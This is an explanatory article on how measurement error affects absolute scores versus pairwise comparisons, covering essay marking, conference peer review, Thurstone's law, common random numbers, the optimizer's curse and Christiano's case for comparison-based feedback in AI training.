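# Noise in value estimates, and whether comparing similar options reduces error

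## Absolute and comparative judgments, and how small differences get lost

People can judge how good things are in two ways. An *absolute judgment* is a score that a judge gives to one option by itself, such as 70 out of 100 for an essay. In a *comparative judgment*, the judge looks at two options and decides which is better. Some papers call absolute judgments "pointwise" or "cardinal" and comparative judgments "pairwise" or "ordinal". Exam boards, scientific conferences and developers of AI systems must choose between the two methods. The choice matters most when two options are nearly equal, because the error in a score can then be larger than the difference in their quality.

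Suppose two essays truly deserve 71 and 74 marks out of 100, and a different marker scores each one. If the markers' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 marks, the weaker essay gets the higher score about 42 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. If the essays deserved 41 and 71, the same markers would put them in the wrong order fewer than 2 times in 100. Averaging the scores of more markers reduces the error slowly. Each essay would need about 60 independent markers to get the original pair in the right order 95 times in 100.

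The 3 marks between the essays are the *value gap*, the true difference in worth between two options. The rest of the difference between their scores is error. The National Foundation for Educational Research in England (NFER) gives the standard decomposition, in which a candidate's actual score is a true score plus some measurement error. In the passage on Character Lab's *Noise* page, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the error into *bias*, which pushes judgments in a consistent direction, and *noise*, which varies unpredictably between judges, occasions or items.

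For comparisons, it matters more whether an error affects both options equally or only one of them. Suppose one marker scores both essays on a day when she is 8 points too generous. She gives 79 and 82 instead of 71 and 74, so the gap is still 3. Her generosity is *shared error*, which disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Now suppose she also dislikes the topic of the better essay and takes off 5 points for it. The scores become 79 and 77, and the order flips. Those 5 points are *item-specific error*, which affects only one option, so subtraction doesn't remove it.

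This division differs from the one between bias and noise, because either kind of error may or may not cancel when one score is subtracted from another. If markers as a profession overrate long essays, that bias cancels when the two essays are equally long but not when one is longer. Differences in leniency between markers are noise across the profession, but a single marker's leniency affects both scores in a pair and so cancels. Kahneman and his co-authors call differences in judges' overall severity "level noise", and differences in how judges react to particular features of a case "pattern noise". They hold that pattern noise is usually larger. If so, subtraction may leave much of the noise in place, because pattern noise cancels only when the two cases share the features that cause it.

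### Agreement and accuracy

Errors are hard to observe directly, so researchers often measure agreement, which is how far different judges, or one judge on two occasions, give the same answer. High agreement does not show that the answers are right. If every marker rewarded length, they would agree closely and misjudge every short, good essay. Walland and Benton (2026) use their field's usual terms in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, where they say that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

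Two examiners can disagree without either being wrong. Ofqual (2019), England's exams regulator, describes an essay on the cusp between "clear" and "detailed" knowledge, to which some examiners give 7 and others 8, and holds that it would be hard to call either mark an error. The example above, however, assumes that an essay has a true mark of exactly 71. One way to keep that assumption is to define the true mark as the average that a very large panel of qualified markers would award, but then anything the whole panel gets wrong no longer counts as error. In other settings, nobody has a true value to check against. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), who studied the reviewing of a large machine-learning conference in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, warned at the outset that no true ranking of the submitted papers exists.

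### Where the error in scores comes from

Judges use the same scale differently. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a lenient reviewer who never goes below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a strict one who never goes above 0.4. Any paper assigned to the strict reviewer loses to any paper assigned to the lenient one. Subtracting each reviewer's average corrects for leniency, given enough scores from each. But reviewers can also stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another. In Wang and Shah's second example, one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 mean the same as another's 0.1 and 0.9. A simple correction cannot fix that, and a complicated one needs more scores per reviewer than most conferences collect. They quote John Langford, who tried to normalise reviewers' scores as program chair of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2012 and found the practice "significantly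 harmful".

Wang and Shah show that reviewers' scores can carry information beyond their order, though many researchers have concluded otherwise. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse 0.7, a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1, and each is randomly assigned a different one of the papers. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, which is the right order with a gap of 0.8. If he gets the worse one, they are 0.7 and 0.3, which is the wrong order with a gap of 0.4. Always picking the higher-scoring paper would therefore be right half the time, the same as guessing. But the larger gap goes with the right order, and this holds in general as long as each reviewer's scores rise with quality. Wang and Shah therefore pick the higher-scoring paper with probability (1 + *w*)/2, where *w* rises with the gap *g* between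 the scores. With *w* = *g*/(1 + *g*), one of the forms they suggest, the rule picks the better paper about 54 times in 100 in this example. The gain is small, but it doesn't require knowing either reviewer's scale or having one reviewer read both papers.

A judge's own scale also shifts over time. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a statistical study of how to recover values from comparisons, lists biases that vary over time among the calibration problems with scores, along with habits of rating too high or too low. A marker who is strict in the morning and more lenient by the afternoon may well give the 74 essay, read first, a lower mark than the 71 essay, read last.

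The words that define the scale add their own error. Daisy Christodoulou, in researchED's *Comparative judgement* (2018), quotes a mark scheme for English in which writing in the top band is "compelling" and writing in the next band down is "highly engaging". Two markers with exactly the same opinion of an essay could place it in different bands. (Christodoulou was director of education at No More Marking, a company that runs comparative marking for schools, so she had a stake in the alternative.)

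Coarse scales produce ties. At NIPS 2016, reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on four features, and the rubric reserved 5 for one submission in a thousand, 4 for the top 3 percent and 3 for the top 30 percent. A reviewer who followed it would give a 3 to about 27 papers in every 100. The conference accepted 568 of 2,425 submissions, or 23 percent, so if reviewers followed the rubric, the cutoff for acceptance would fall among the papers scored 3. Averaging over features and reviewers breaks some of these ties, but Shah and colleagues found that a significant fraction of the scores were still tied, and they recommended rankings to reduce the problem. They had also asked reviewers to rank the papers they had read after the ordinary reviews were in, and 2,189 did so. The conference did not use the rankings in its decisions.

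Differences are lost in a similar way when scores bunch at the top of a scale. Leniency is normally an error that both scores share, so it doesn't change the gap between them. But if a marker is 30 points too generous on a scale that ends at 100, essays that deserve 71 and 74 both get 100, and subtracting one score from the other can't recover the 3-mark difference.

### Christiano's argument for comparisons

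In *Optimizing with comparisons*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI system that learns from a person's approval of its actions. In the obvious scheme, the person rates each action *a* with a number V(*a*) between 0 and 1, and the system learns to take actions that earn high ratings. Christiano imagined rating actions himself and found it hard. His opinion of an action depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done, and he often had no sense of how good an option was in isolation.

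Christiano then says that for the scheme to work, the ratings must be both sensitive and highly consistent. If two actions differ slightly in quality but get the same rating, the system has no incentive to make small improvements. And a rating of 0.63 for today's action is meaningful only if the rater would have given yesterday's slightly worse action 0.62. These requirements conflict. A rater who gives every decent action 0.6 is very consistent but doesn't reward small improvements, while one who tries to register every slight difference will be inconsistent in the hundredths place from day to day. Christiano adds that even if the ratings are sensitive and consistent on average, a direct comparison could have avoided any noise in them.

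In his alternative, the person gives a comparison C(*a*, *a*′) between −1 and 1, which is positive if *a* is the better action and larger the greater its advantage. Swapping the actions only flips the sign, so C(*a*, *a*′) = −C(*a*′, *a*). He argues that most training methods need only this comparison, because they work by changing the system and checking whether the new version does better than the old one. For most of the uses he has in mind, he would accept bare verdicts of +1 or −1, and he handles verdicts that run in cycles by treating the comparison as a game between two players. He concedes that absolute ratings would be fine if a rater had unlimited time to list the possible actions, work out what the system was capable of and rate accordingly, but he does not expect real raters to be in that position.

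Christiano offers introspection and reasoning here, with no data. His description of the rater's difficulty is convincing, and the tension between sensitivity and consistency is real. But his step about noise depends on an assumption he does not defend, that looking at both options changes what the rater does, for instance by directing her attention to where they differ. If she instead privately rates each action and announces which number is higher, the comparison contains all the item-specific error of the two ratings. Seeing both options may well change how people judge, but this has to be shown for each kind of judgment.

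### Three claims that people run together

Advocates of comparison often move between claims that need different support. One claim is that subtracting one estimate from another removes the error they share. This is arithmetic and always true, but how much it helps depends on how much of the error is shared, which varies from field to field. The formula for the error of a difference gives the exact relationship. Subtraction doesn't require anyone to make a comparative judgment. It works with two separate scores from the same marker on the same morning. It also works with scores from different markers after correcting for each marker's severity, if differences in severity are the only problem.

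A separate, psychological claim is that people judge better when they see both options. Christodoulou points out that most of us struggle to place a shade of blue on a scale from 1 to 10 or to state a line's exact length, but can easily find the darker of two shades or the longer of two lines. *Is It All Relative?*, a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, makes a similar case for judgments about people, such as ratings of employees' performance, and finds comparative ratings more valid than absolute ones in the research it covers. Those comparative ratings place a person relative to other individuals or groups, which is looser than choosing between two options. The psychological claim is also about what the judge sees, not the form of the answer, since someone can read two essays side by side and still give each a score.

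The third claim is that comparisons give better final estimates for the same effort. This can be false even if people judge better with both options in view, because a verdict of "better" carries less information than a score, each comparison requires the judge to read two essays, and a statistical model must combine many verdicts into a scale. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) concludes, from experiments and theoretical bounds, that comparisons give better estimates only when the noise in a single comparison is low enough relative to the noise in a single score. The threshold does not depend on the number of items or judgments, so the paper recommends collecting a few comparisons and a few scores, estimating the noise in each, and then choosing a method.

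The claim about economy can also be true even if the psychological one is false. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), point out that comparative marking of exams differs from ordinary marking in several ways. Many judges look at each essay, where ordinary marking usually employs one. The judges use a very simple mark scheme, and a statistical model processes their verdicts, whereas ordinary marks usually go to the candidate unchanged. Any of these differences could improve the results even if placing two essays side by side didn't improve anyone's judgment.

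An experiment on shades of blue may support the claim that people judge better when they can see both options, but it gives an exam board almost no information about cost. A trial in which comparative marking outperforms a single marker is relevant to cost, though it doesn't by itself show that comparing caused the better result.

### Close in value and alike in features

Writers on comparison often recommend it for "similar" options, which can mean options that are close in value or options that are alike in most of their features. The essays worth 71 and 74 are close in value, but they might have almost no features in common if one is a funny, badly spelled story and the other is a correct, dull description of a town. Two copies of a mathematical proof, one with a wrong sign in the third line, are alike in nearly every feature and may be far apart in value.

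Comparison is most likely to reduce error when the options are two versions of the same thing, because a judge's errors often come from particular features. A marker who likes seaside settings will overrate two drafts of the same seaside story by about the same amount, so the error largely cancels when she compares them. If only one of the pieces is set by the sea, she will overrate only that one, and the error will remain. Comparing two drafts may also be easier, since she can skip what they share and look at the paragraph that changed. Closeness in value doesn't make errors cancel, and it makes any judgment harder because there is less difference to detect. The story and the description of the town have marks that are just as close, but comparing them is much less likely to help because the judge has to weigh humour against spelling whether she reads them together or a week apart.

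## Theory: when the errors in two judgments cancel

Independent markers whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 put the 74-mark essay ahead of the 71-mark essay about 58 times in 100. That figure assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the errors tend to rise and fall together, the better essay comes first more often, by an amount that depends on the correlation between them.

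### The error of a difference

Write the better essay's score as its true mark *v*₁ plus an error *e*₁, and the other's as *v*₂ + *e*₂. Subtracting one from the other gives (*v*₁ − *v*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂), which is the value gap plus the difference between the errors. If each error averages zero, the variance of that second part (the square of its standard deviation) is the average of (*e*₁ − *e*₂)². Multiplying out the square gives *e*₁² + *e*₂² − 2*e*₁*e*₂. The first two terms average σ₁² and σ₂², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors. The product *e*₁*e*₂ averages *r*σ₁σ₂, where *r* is their correlation. So:

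Var(*e*₁ − *e*₂) = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂

When both errors have the same standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the difference is *s* = σ√(2(1 − *r*)). With bell-curve errors and a gap of *g*, the better option comes first with probability Φ(*g*/*s*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. For the two essays, with *g* = 3 and σ = 10, the formula gives:

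| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Better essay first | Independent markers per essay with the same effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 20.0 | 56% | none |
| 0 | 14.1 | 58% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 62% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 75% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 98% | 100 |

Most of the improvement comes when the correlation is close to 1. A correlation of 0.5 adds only about 4 correct orderings in 100, while a correlation of 0.99 has the same effect for this pair as making the gap ten times wider.

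If each error is the sum of a shared part and an item-specific part, all independent of one another, the correlation is the fraction of the error variance that the two scores share. For example, if a marker's scores are typically off by 10 marks and the correlation is 0.99, the part of the error specific to each essay is typically only about 1 mark. A correlation that high is a demanding condition, and using a single marker does not guarantee it.

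Even perfectly correlated errors don't fully cancel if they are larger for one option than for the other. Suppose a marker's good mood adds 8 marks to one essay and 4 to the other, and her bad mood takes off the same amounts. The errors are perfectly correlated, but the difference between the essays' marks is still wrong by 4 in either mood.

### Thurstone's law

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, built the same formula into a theory of how people compare things. He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on several occasions doesn't always prefer the same one. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. He called the spread of these impressions the specimen's "discriminal dispersion", and he assumed that on each occasion the person prefers whichever specimen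 makes the stronger impression. *Three Psychophysical Laws* gives the resulting law in this form:

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the typical impressions that the two specimens make, σ₁ and σ₂ are the dispersions of those impressions, and *r* is the correlation between the two fluctuations within a single comparison. *x*₁₂ is the proportion of verdicts for the first specimen, converted into standard deviations, so it is 0 for 50 percent, about 0.67 for 75 percent and about 2.1 for 98 percent. The law reverses the essay calculation by working out the gap from the proportion of verdicts. If someone prefers the better essay 75 percent of the time, and the standard deviation of the difference is 4.5, the gap must be about 0.67 × 4.5, or 3 marks.

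The formula doesn't refer to any physical quantity, so it applies to the excellence of handwriting as well as to the heaviness of weights. But the scale it produces measures impressions. Thurstone's law describes noise and has no term for bias, so if a judge always overrates long essays, their values of *S* include the overrating.

Thurstone's full law also has more unknowns than anyone can solve for, because each pair of specimens could have its own correlation, and every observed proportion would then bring a new unknown. Thurstone therefore assumed one correlation for all pairs. Even then, a researcher needs at least five specimens, and the arithmetic for a long series was almost prohibitive by hand. He also listed simpler versions. Case III sets the correlation to zero. Case V also makes all the dispersions equal, which reduces the law to *S*₁ − *S*₂ = 1.4142 *x*₁₂, with the common dispersion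 as the unit. (The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure but uses a slightly different curve.) Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and warned that its assumption of equal dispersions "should not be made without experimental test". In a later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, he described a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

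Setting the correlation to zero preserves the proportions of the scale if all pairs have the same correlation and the dispersions are equal, because every gap stretches by the same factor. It distorts them when some pairs share more error than others. Suppose two drafts of one essay are 3 marks apart and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, while two unrelated essays are 9.5 marks apart and their errors are uncorrelated. The better piece wins about 75 percent of comparisons in both pairs, so Case V gives both pairs the same gap, although the true gap between the unrelated essays is about three times the gap between the drafts.

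Thurstone described two effects that could make the errors correlate. A judge in a generous mood will see more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast can make it negative, because an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. He expected contrast to be slight for complicated things like handwriting, and slighter still for specimens close together on the scale, so he considered it safe to assume a correlation of zero for them. But he didn't account for the judge's mood in that argument, and he reported no measurements of the correlation in the paper. He said he was setting it to zero to simplify the equation.

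He expected a correlation near zero for pairs of options that are close in value. The usual advice to compare similar options depends on the options having similar features, so his expectation doesn't contradict it, though it may seem to.

### Why similar options should share error

A marker reacts in the same way to the features that two options share, as with the two drafts of the seaside story, so the errors in judging similar options should be highly correlated. Researchers have used the same reasoning to explain how TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, could choose good moves even though its estimates of its chances of winning were inaccurate. Similarity also plays a role in theories of choice between consumer goods or gambles.

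Suppose the marker's error variance is 100, of which 20 comes from her mood, 60 from her reactions to features and 20 from slips such as misreading a sentence. If she scores two unrelated essays in one morning, and her reactions to them are independent, the errors share only her mood, so their correlation is 0.2. When the essays' true values differ by 3 marks, she ranks them correctly 59 percent of the time, hardly more often than two separate markers would. If she instead scores two drafts that have all the relevant features in common, the correlation is 0.8 and she ranks them correctly 68 percent of the time. All the remaining error in the comparison comes from slips, and making the drafts more alike would not remove them.

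Tests of language models provide real measurements of this. A model's score depends partly on which questions the test includes and partly on chance, because the model may answer the same question differently a second time. When two models take the same test, an easy set of questions raises both scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question, and calls the gain in precision "free". The gain requires only that the models tend to get the same questions wrong, which Miller expects even of unrelated models.

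*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two kinds of error. One example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. If the analyst ignores that both models answered the same questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Pairing the results by question or averaging many answers to each question, alone, reduces this to about 4 points. Doing both reduces it to 1 or 2 points, which lowers the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

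Pairing alone helps less than one might expect. Across many tests, Wang found that the variance of the paired difference between two models of similar ability is about the same as the variance of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 in the formula above, which would raise the figure for the two essays only from 58 percent to 62 percent. Most of the remaining variance usually comes from randomness in each model's own answers.

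The pattern was stronger when Wang compared two models that had started training from the same saved state. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the error from the choice of questions was only about a sixth as large as the error from the models' randomness. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per question, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive stages of training. The models were similar enough to share nearly all of the error from the questions, but each had its own random error, which only averaging reduced. All of Wang's data come from tests with answers that a program can check, so the proportions may differ for judgments of quality.

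### Correlation created on purpose

People who run simulations can make errors correlated on purpose. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a faster clerk would shorten its queue. It simulates a day with each clerk, using random numbers to decide when customers arrive and how much work each one brings. If the slower clerk happens to get a busy day and the faster clerk a quiet one, the comparison will overstate how much the faster clerk shortens the queue. To avoid this, the bank can give both clerks the same simulated customers. This technique is called *common random numbers*.

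Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, start from the same variance formula. The variances of the two results depend on the systems under study, and pairing the runs does not change them, but the person running the simulation can control the correlation. Running the systems independently makes the correlation zero, and running them on the same random numbers is meant to make it positive.

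They also prove a precise version of the claim about similar options. When a series of systems becomes more and more like another system, and each is run against it on the same random numbers, the variance of the difference in output goes to zero, provided that the outputs also converge and extreme results are not too common. Each random number should do the same job in both systems. If a number sets a customer's arrival time in one simulation and the time taken to serve a customer in the other, the variance of the difference generally stays above zero however alike the systems become.

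Using the same random numbers can also increase the variance. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments with an ordinary inventory model in which the technique did this by producing a negative correlation. This could happen because heavy demand reduces storage costs for a shop with large stocks but causes a shop with small stocks to lose sales, while light demand has the opposite effects. Glasserman and Yao's guarantees therefore require both systems to respond in the same direction to the same change.

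A marker who reads two essays in one morning resembles the simulated clerks, because her mood and her idea of the standard are roughly the same for both. But nobody can arrange for her to make the same misreading in both essays. A difference in content can also act like the difference in stock levels, since an impatient mood may lower the mark of a slow, careful essay and raise that of a brisk one.

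### When asking for a comparison helps

When one marker scores two essays separately, subtracting one score from the other removes the error they share. If she compares the essays by privately scoring each, the comparison adds nothing to that subtraction. Asking for a comparison therefore helps only if it makes the two judgments share more of her error or gives her information that the separate scores lacked.

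It could do either. With the essays side by side, she may hold both to the same standard, which would otherwise have drifted between readings. She may notice that one essay answers a part of the question that the other leaves out, and that she herself had overlooked that part. A comparison can also preserve a difference that a coarse scale would round away.

Using the same invented numbers, suppose the marker puts the two drafts side by side and rereads the paragraph that changed. If this reduces the variance from her slips from 20 to 2, she orders the drafts correctly 93 percent of the time. Her separate scores would give the right order 68 percent of the time, and scores from two different markers, one per draft, would do so 58 percent of the time if their errors are independent. A trial that tested her comparisons against scores from two different markers would therefore show a 35-point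 improvement, but 10 of those points would come from using the same marker for both drafts. A fair test would check a judge's comparisons against the difference between the same judge's separate scores, with both collected under similar conditions.

Putting options side by side may create contrast, which can make the errors negatively correlated. For close pairs, a negative correlation does little harm. In the table above, the worst possible correlation lowers the success rate only from 58 percent to 56, while a high positive correlation can raise it to almost 100. This assumes that contrast doesn't change the size of each error, which may not be true of a judge who overreacts to small differences.

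### Bias that belongs to one option

The errors so far average out to zero. Suppose instead that a marker consistently gives long essays 5 marks too many, and only the 71-mark essay is long. On average she will score it 76, 2 marks above the 74-mark essay. Correlated noise doesn't help here, because the bias affects only one of the essays, so subtracting one score from the other removes none of it.

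Reducing the noise makes her verdicts worse, because random error sometimes outweighs her bias and puts the better essay first. She ranks the better essay first 44 percent of the time when her errors are uncorrelated, 33 percent at a correlation of 0.9, and 8 percent at 0.99. Her verdicts also become more consistent, so an exam board that looked only at agreement between markers would wrongly conclude that its marking had improved. Two markers who have this bias, but whose random errors are independent of each other's, would agree on the order about 51 percent of the time when each marker's own errors are uncorrelated and 85 percent at a correlation of 0.99.

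Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for longer essays. Fitting a Thurstone or Bradley–Terry model to their verdicts doesn't remove it either, because the model's estimate of each essay's value will include the effect of length. Comparing essays of equal length would remove that effect.

### Close pairs are still hard

The probability of a correct order depends on the gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference, so a smaller gap makes the task harder unless the error also shrinks. At a correlation of 0.9, the marker would get a 3-mark gap right 75 percent of the time. To judge a 1.5-mark gap as reliably, she would need a correlation of 0.975. Two independent markers would get a 30-mark gap right 98 percent of the time.

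So if judges often get near-equal pairs wrong when comparing them, that is evidence against comparison only if separate scores would have done better on the same pairs. Similarly, a study in which people compared very different options and scored similar ones can't show that comparing is more accurate.

In Glasserman and Yao's result, the noise in the difference between two systems simulated with common random numbers goes to zero as the systems become identical, but so does the difference itself. In the simplest case, a small change to a system alters every simulated result in proportion to the size of the change. Halving the change then halves both the difference and its noise, so the chance of ranking the systems correctly stays the same. With independent runs, only the difference would halve, and that chance would fall towards 50%. The advantage of common random numbers therefore grows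 as the systems become more alike, even though the correct order becomes no easier to find.

For human judges, whether similarity makes options easier to compare depends on what makes them similar. Options can be so alike that a judge has almost no basis for ranking them. If a writer makes ten independent improvements to a draft, each worth the same amount and each open to the same independent misjudgment, the gap in value from the original is ten times as large as for one improvement, but the noise is only about three times as large, so it is easier to rank the heavily revised draft above the original than a draft with a single change.

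### What a wrong choice costs

When a judge tries to pick the better of two options, the loss from choosing the worse one is the gap in value between them, *g*. The expected loss is this gap multiplied by the chance of a mistake, or *g* × Φ(−*g*/*s*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference. It is zero when the options are equal, because either choice is equally good, and nearly zero when they are very far apart, because mistakes are so rare. It peaks at about 0.17*s*, when the gap is about three quarters of *s* and the judge is wrong about 23 times in 100.

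For independent markers with errors of 10 marks, the expected loss peaks at 2.4 marks, when the gap between the essays is about 10.6. The essays 3 marks apart are ranked in the wrong order 42 percent of the time, but the expected loss is only 1.2 marks. For a 30-mark gap, it is 0.5 marks. Mistakes between near-equals are frequent but each loses little value, so a judge's percentage of correct verdicts is a poor measure of how much value her mistakes lose.

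Small mistakes add up when someone makes a long series of them. A writer might propose 100 changes to a text, each equally likely to make it 3 marks better or 3 marks worse, on a scale with no upper limit. After each change, she keeps whichever version a judge prefers. If the judge is right 58 percent of the time, the text improves by about 25 marks on average. At 75 percent, it improves by about 75 marks, and at 98 percent by about 145. Christiano worries about this situation, in which a system learns through many small improvements and needs each one to be recognised.

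The calculation also assumes that the stakes are proportional to the gap. When a conference rejects a paper nearly as good as one it accepts, the choice barely affects the programme, but the rejected authors may lose a great deal.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest score creates another problem, because that score's error is likely to be positive even when every score is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worse than estimated.

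The effect is large when the options are equal. With three options of the same true value and independent errors, the highest score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The figure is about 1.5 with ten options and about 2 with thirty. If ten essays all deserve 71 and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the top essay will get about 86. Picking it does no harm, since the others are just as good, but anyone who believes the 86 will think they have found an exceptional essay.

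Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation of three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The overestimate is larger than they first reported, and it shrinks more slowly as the spacing grows. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. With a spacing of two standard deviations, the corrected figures are 92 percent and 0.21.

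Shared error weakens the curse because raising all the scores equally doesn't change which option comes top. Only item-specific error can inflate the winner's score on average. For ten equal options, the expected overestimate is about 1.5σ√(1 − *r*). In the essay example, it falls from 15 marks when the errors are uncorrelated to about 5 when their correlation is 0.9. The winner's score may still be far off because the marker was generous to everyone that day, but choosing the top essay doesn't change that error.

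The curse remains when judges compare options instead of scoring them. If a judge compares every pair among ten equally good essays and picks each winner at random, one essay will usually win at least six of its nine comparisons. A model that converts wins into values will then rate that essay above the rest.

To correct the estimates, Smith and Winkler combine each one with prior knowledge about options of that kind. Suppose the true marks of essays for this exam have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the scoring errors also have a standard deviation of 10. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate is then halfway between the average and the score, so a score of 86 becomes 73. If all the scores are equally noisy and the essays come from the same population, this correction changes the estimates but not their ranking.

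The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explanation of the paper for general readers, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest is 60. Someone who trusts the labels will pick the box marked 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50. Other commenters objected that the correction needs a prior estimate and some knowledge of how noisy each label is, and that these may be wrong too.

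Statisticians can also correct the winner's estimate directly. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, construct estimates and confidence intervals that allow for choosing an option because it came top. A simpler remedy, where possible, is to have another marker score the winning essay independently. The new score had no part in the choice, so its error is as likely to be negative as positive.

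## Theory: what a comparison leaves out

A marker who says only that one essay is better than another doesn't say how much better it is or whether either is any good. Her verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one *bit* of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. A predictable verdict carries less, about 0.14 bits on average if the better essay wins 98 comparisons in 100. A mark from 0 to 100 could carry more than 6 bits, although much of the variation in marks is noise. Asking for comparisons therefore gives up some information in the hope of reducing error.

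### Turning scores into comparisons

Comparisons may seem to add nothing to scores, since anyone who has two scores can see which is higher. A theorem called the *data processing inequality* supports this objection. It states that processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe. An estimate based on the order of some scores therefore can't be better than the best estimate based on the scores themselves.

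*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* argues that this objection holds only if people compare two things by first scoring each one. A marker who privately scores both essays and then gives only a verdict is just discarding the size of the difference. But if seeing both essays changes what she notices, her verdict comes from different data with different noise, and the theorem doesn't apply. In most of the paper's seven experiments, direct comparisons were less noisy than orderings derived from scores.

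### The information in a verdict

Suppose a marker could state the difference between two essays as a number, with an error whose standard deviation is *s*. Averaging *n* such numbers gives an estimate with variance *s*²/*n*, so statisticians say that each contributes 1/*s*² of information. Under Thurstone's model, the better essay wins with probability Φ(*z*), where *z* = *g*/*s* is the gap measured in standard deviations. When the gap grows slightly, this probability rises at a rate of φ(*z*)/*s*, where φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. A single verdict, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has variance Φ(*z*)(1 − Φ(*z*)). The information in the verdict is the square of the rate divided by this variance. Compared with a numerical difference that has the same noise, a verdict therefore retains this fraction:

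φ(*z*)² / [Φ(*z*)(1 − Φ(*z*))]

At a gap of zero, the height of the curve is 1/√(2π) and the variance is 1/4, so the fraction is 2/π, or about 64 percent. It falls quickly as the gap widens:

| Gap, in standard deviations of the difference | Better essay wins | Information retained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

A judge who never makes mistakes gives the same verdict whether the gap is 3 marks or 30, so her verdicts show which essay is better but not by how much. Some noise helps in measuring the gap. Verdicts are most informative about the size of a 3-mark gap when *s* is about 1.9 marks, which means the better essay wins about 94 percent of the time.

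These figures are for a *forced choice*, in which the judge cannot answer "equal". Allowing that answer raises the 64 percent to as much as 81 percent, and using four grades from "much worse" to "much better" raises it to 88 percent. The 81 and 88 percent figures assume that the judge puts the boundaries between grades in the best places and keeps them there.

The same calculation shows when one comparison beats two independent ratings for estimating a tiny gap. If each rating has an error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent ratings has variance 2σ². If the errors in a comparison have correlation *r*, the variance is 2σ²(1 − *r*), but the comparison retains only 2/π of the information. The comparison is therefore more accurate when 1 − *r* is less than 2/π, or *r* is above about 0.36. This result assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, that their size is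 known and that each essay is judged with as much error in a comparison as in a rating. It also treats one comparison as taking the same effort as two ratings, since both require reading two essays.

If the same marker would have rated both essays, her ratings share error too, so the comparison must reduce the variance of the difference further, to at least 36 percent below what her two ratings would give.

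The threshold is also higher for a large set of essays. A rating can be measured against the average of all the other ratings, which has little noise, but a comparison includes the error in judging the opposing essay. If markers compare every pair equally often, the essays are nearly equal in value, and both methods involve the same amount of reading, the required correlation rises from 0.36 for two essays to about 0.68 for many.

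### From verdicts to a scale

The Bradley–Terry model estimates essays' values from verdicts. It sets the chance that essay *i* beats essay *j* at 1/(1 + e^−(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ)), where *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the essays' values. Odds therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each comparison, so the odds of A beating C are 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Thurstone's Case V gives 91 percent, so the two models usually give similar results in practice.

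A program usually fits the model by finding the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. It raises an essay's value if the essay has won more often than the current values predict and lowers it if the essay has won less often, until every essay's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If an essay wins all its comparisons, a higher value always fits better, so its estimate grows without limit unless the analyst sets a bound or adds prior knowledge.

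The resulting scale has no fixed zero. Adding 20 to every essay's value leaves every difference, and so every predicted verdict, unchanged. By convention, analysts usually make the values average zero. A set of weak essays and a set of strong ones could produce identical tables of verdicts, so an exam board that wants to set a pass mark needs information beyond the comparisons, such as essays whose grades it already knows.

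### The best attainable error

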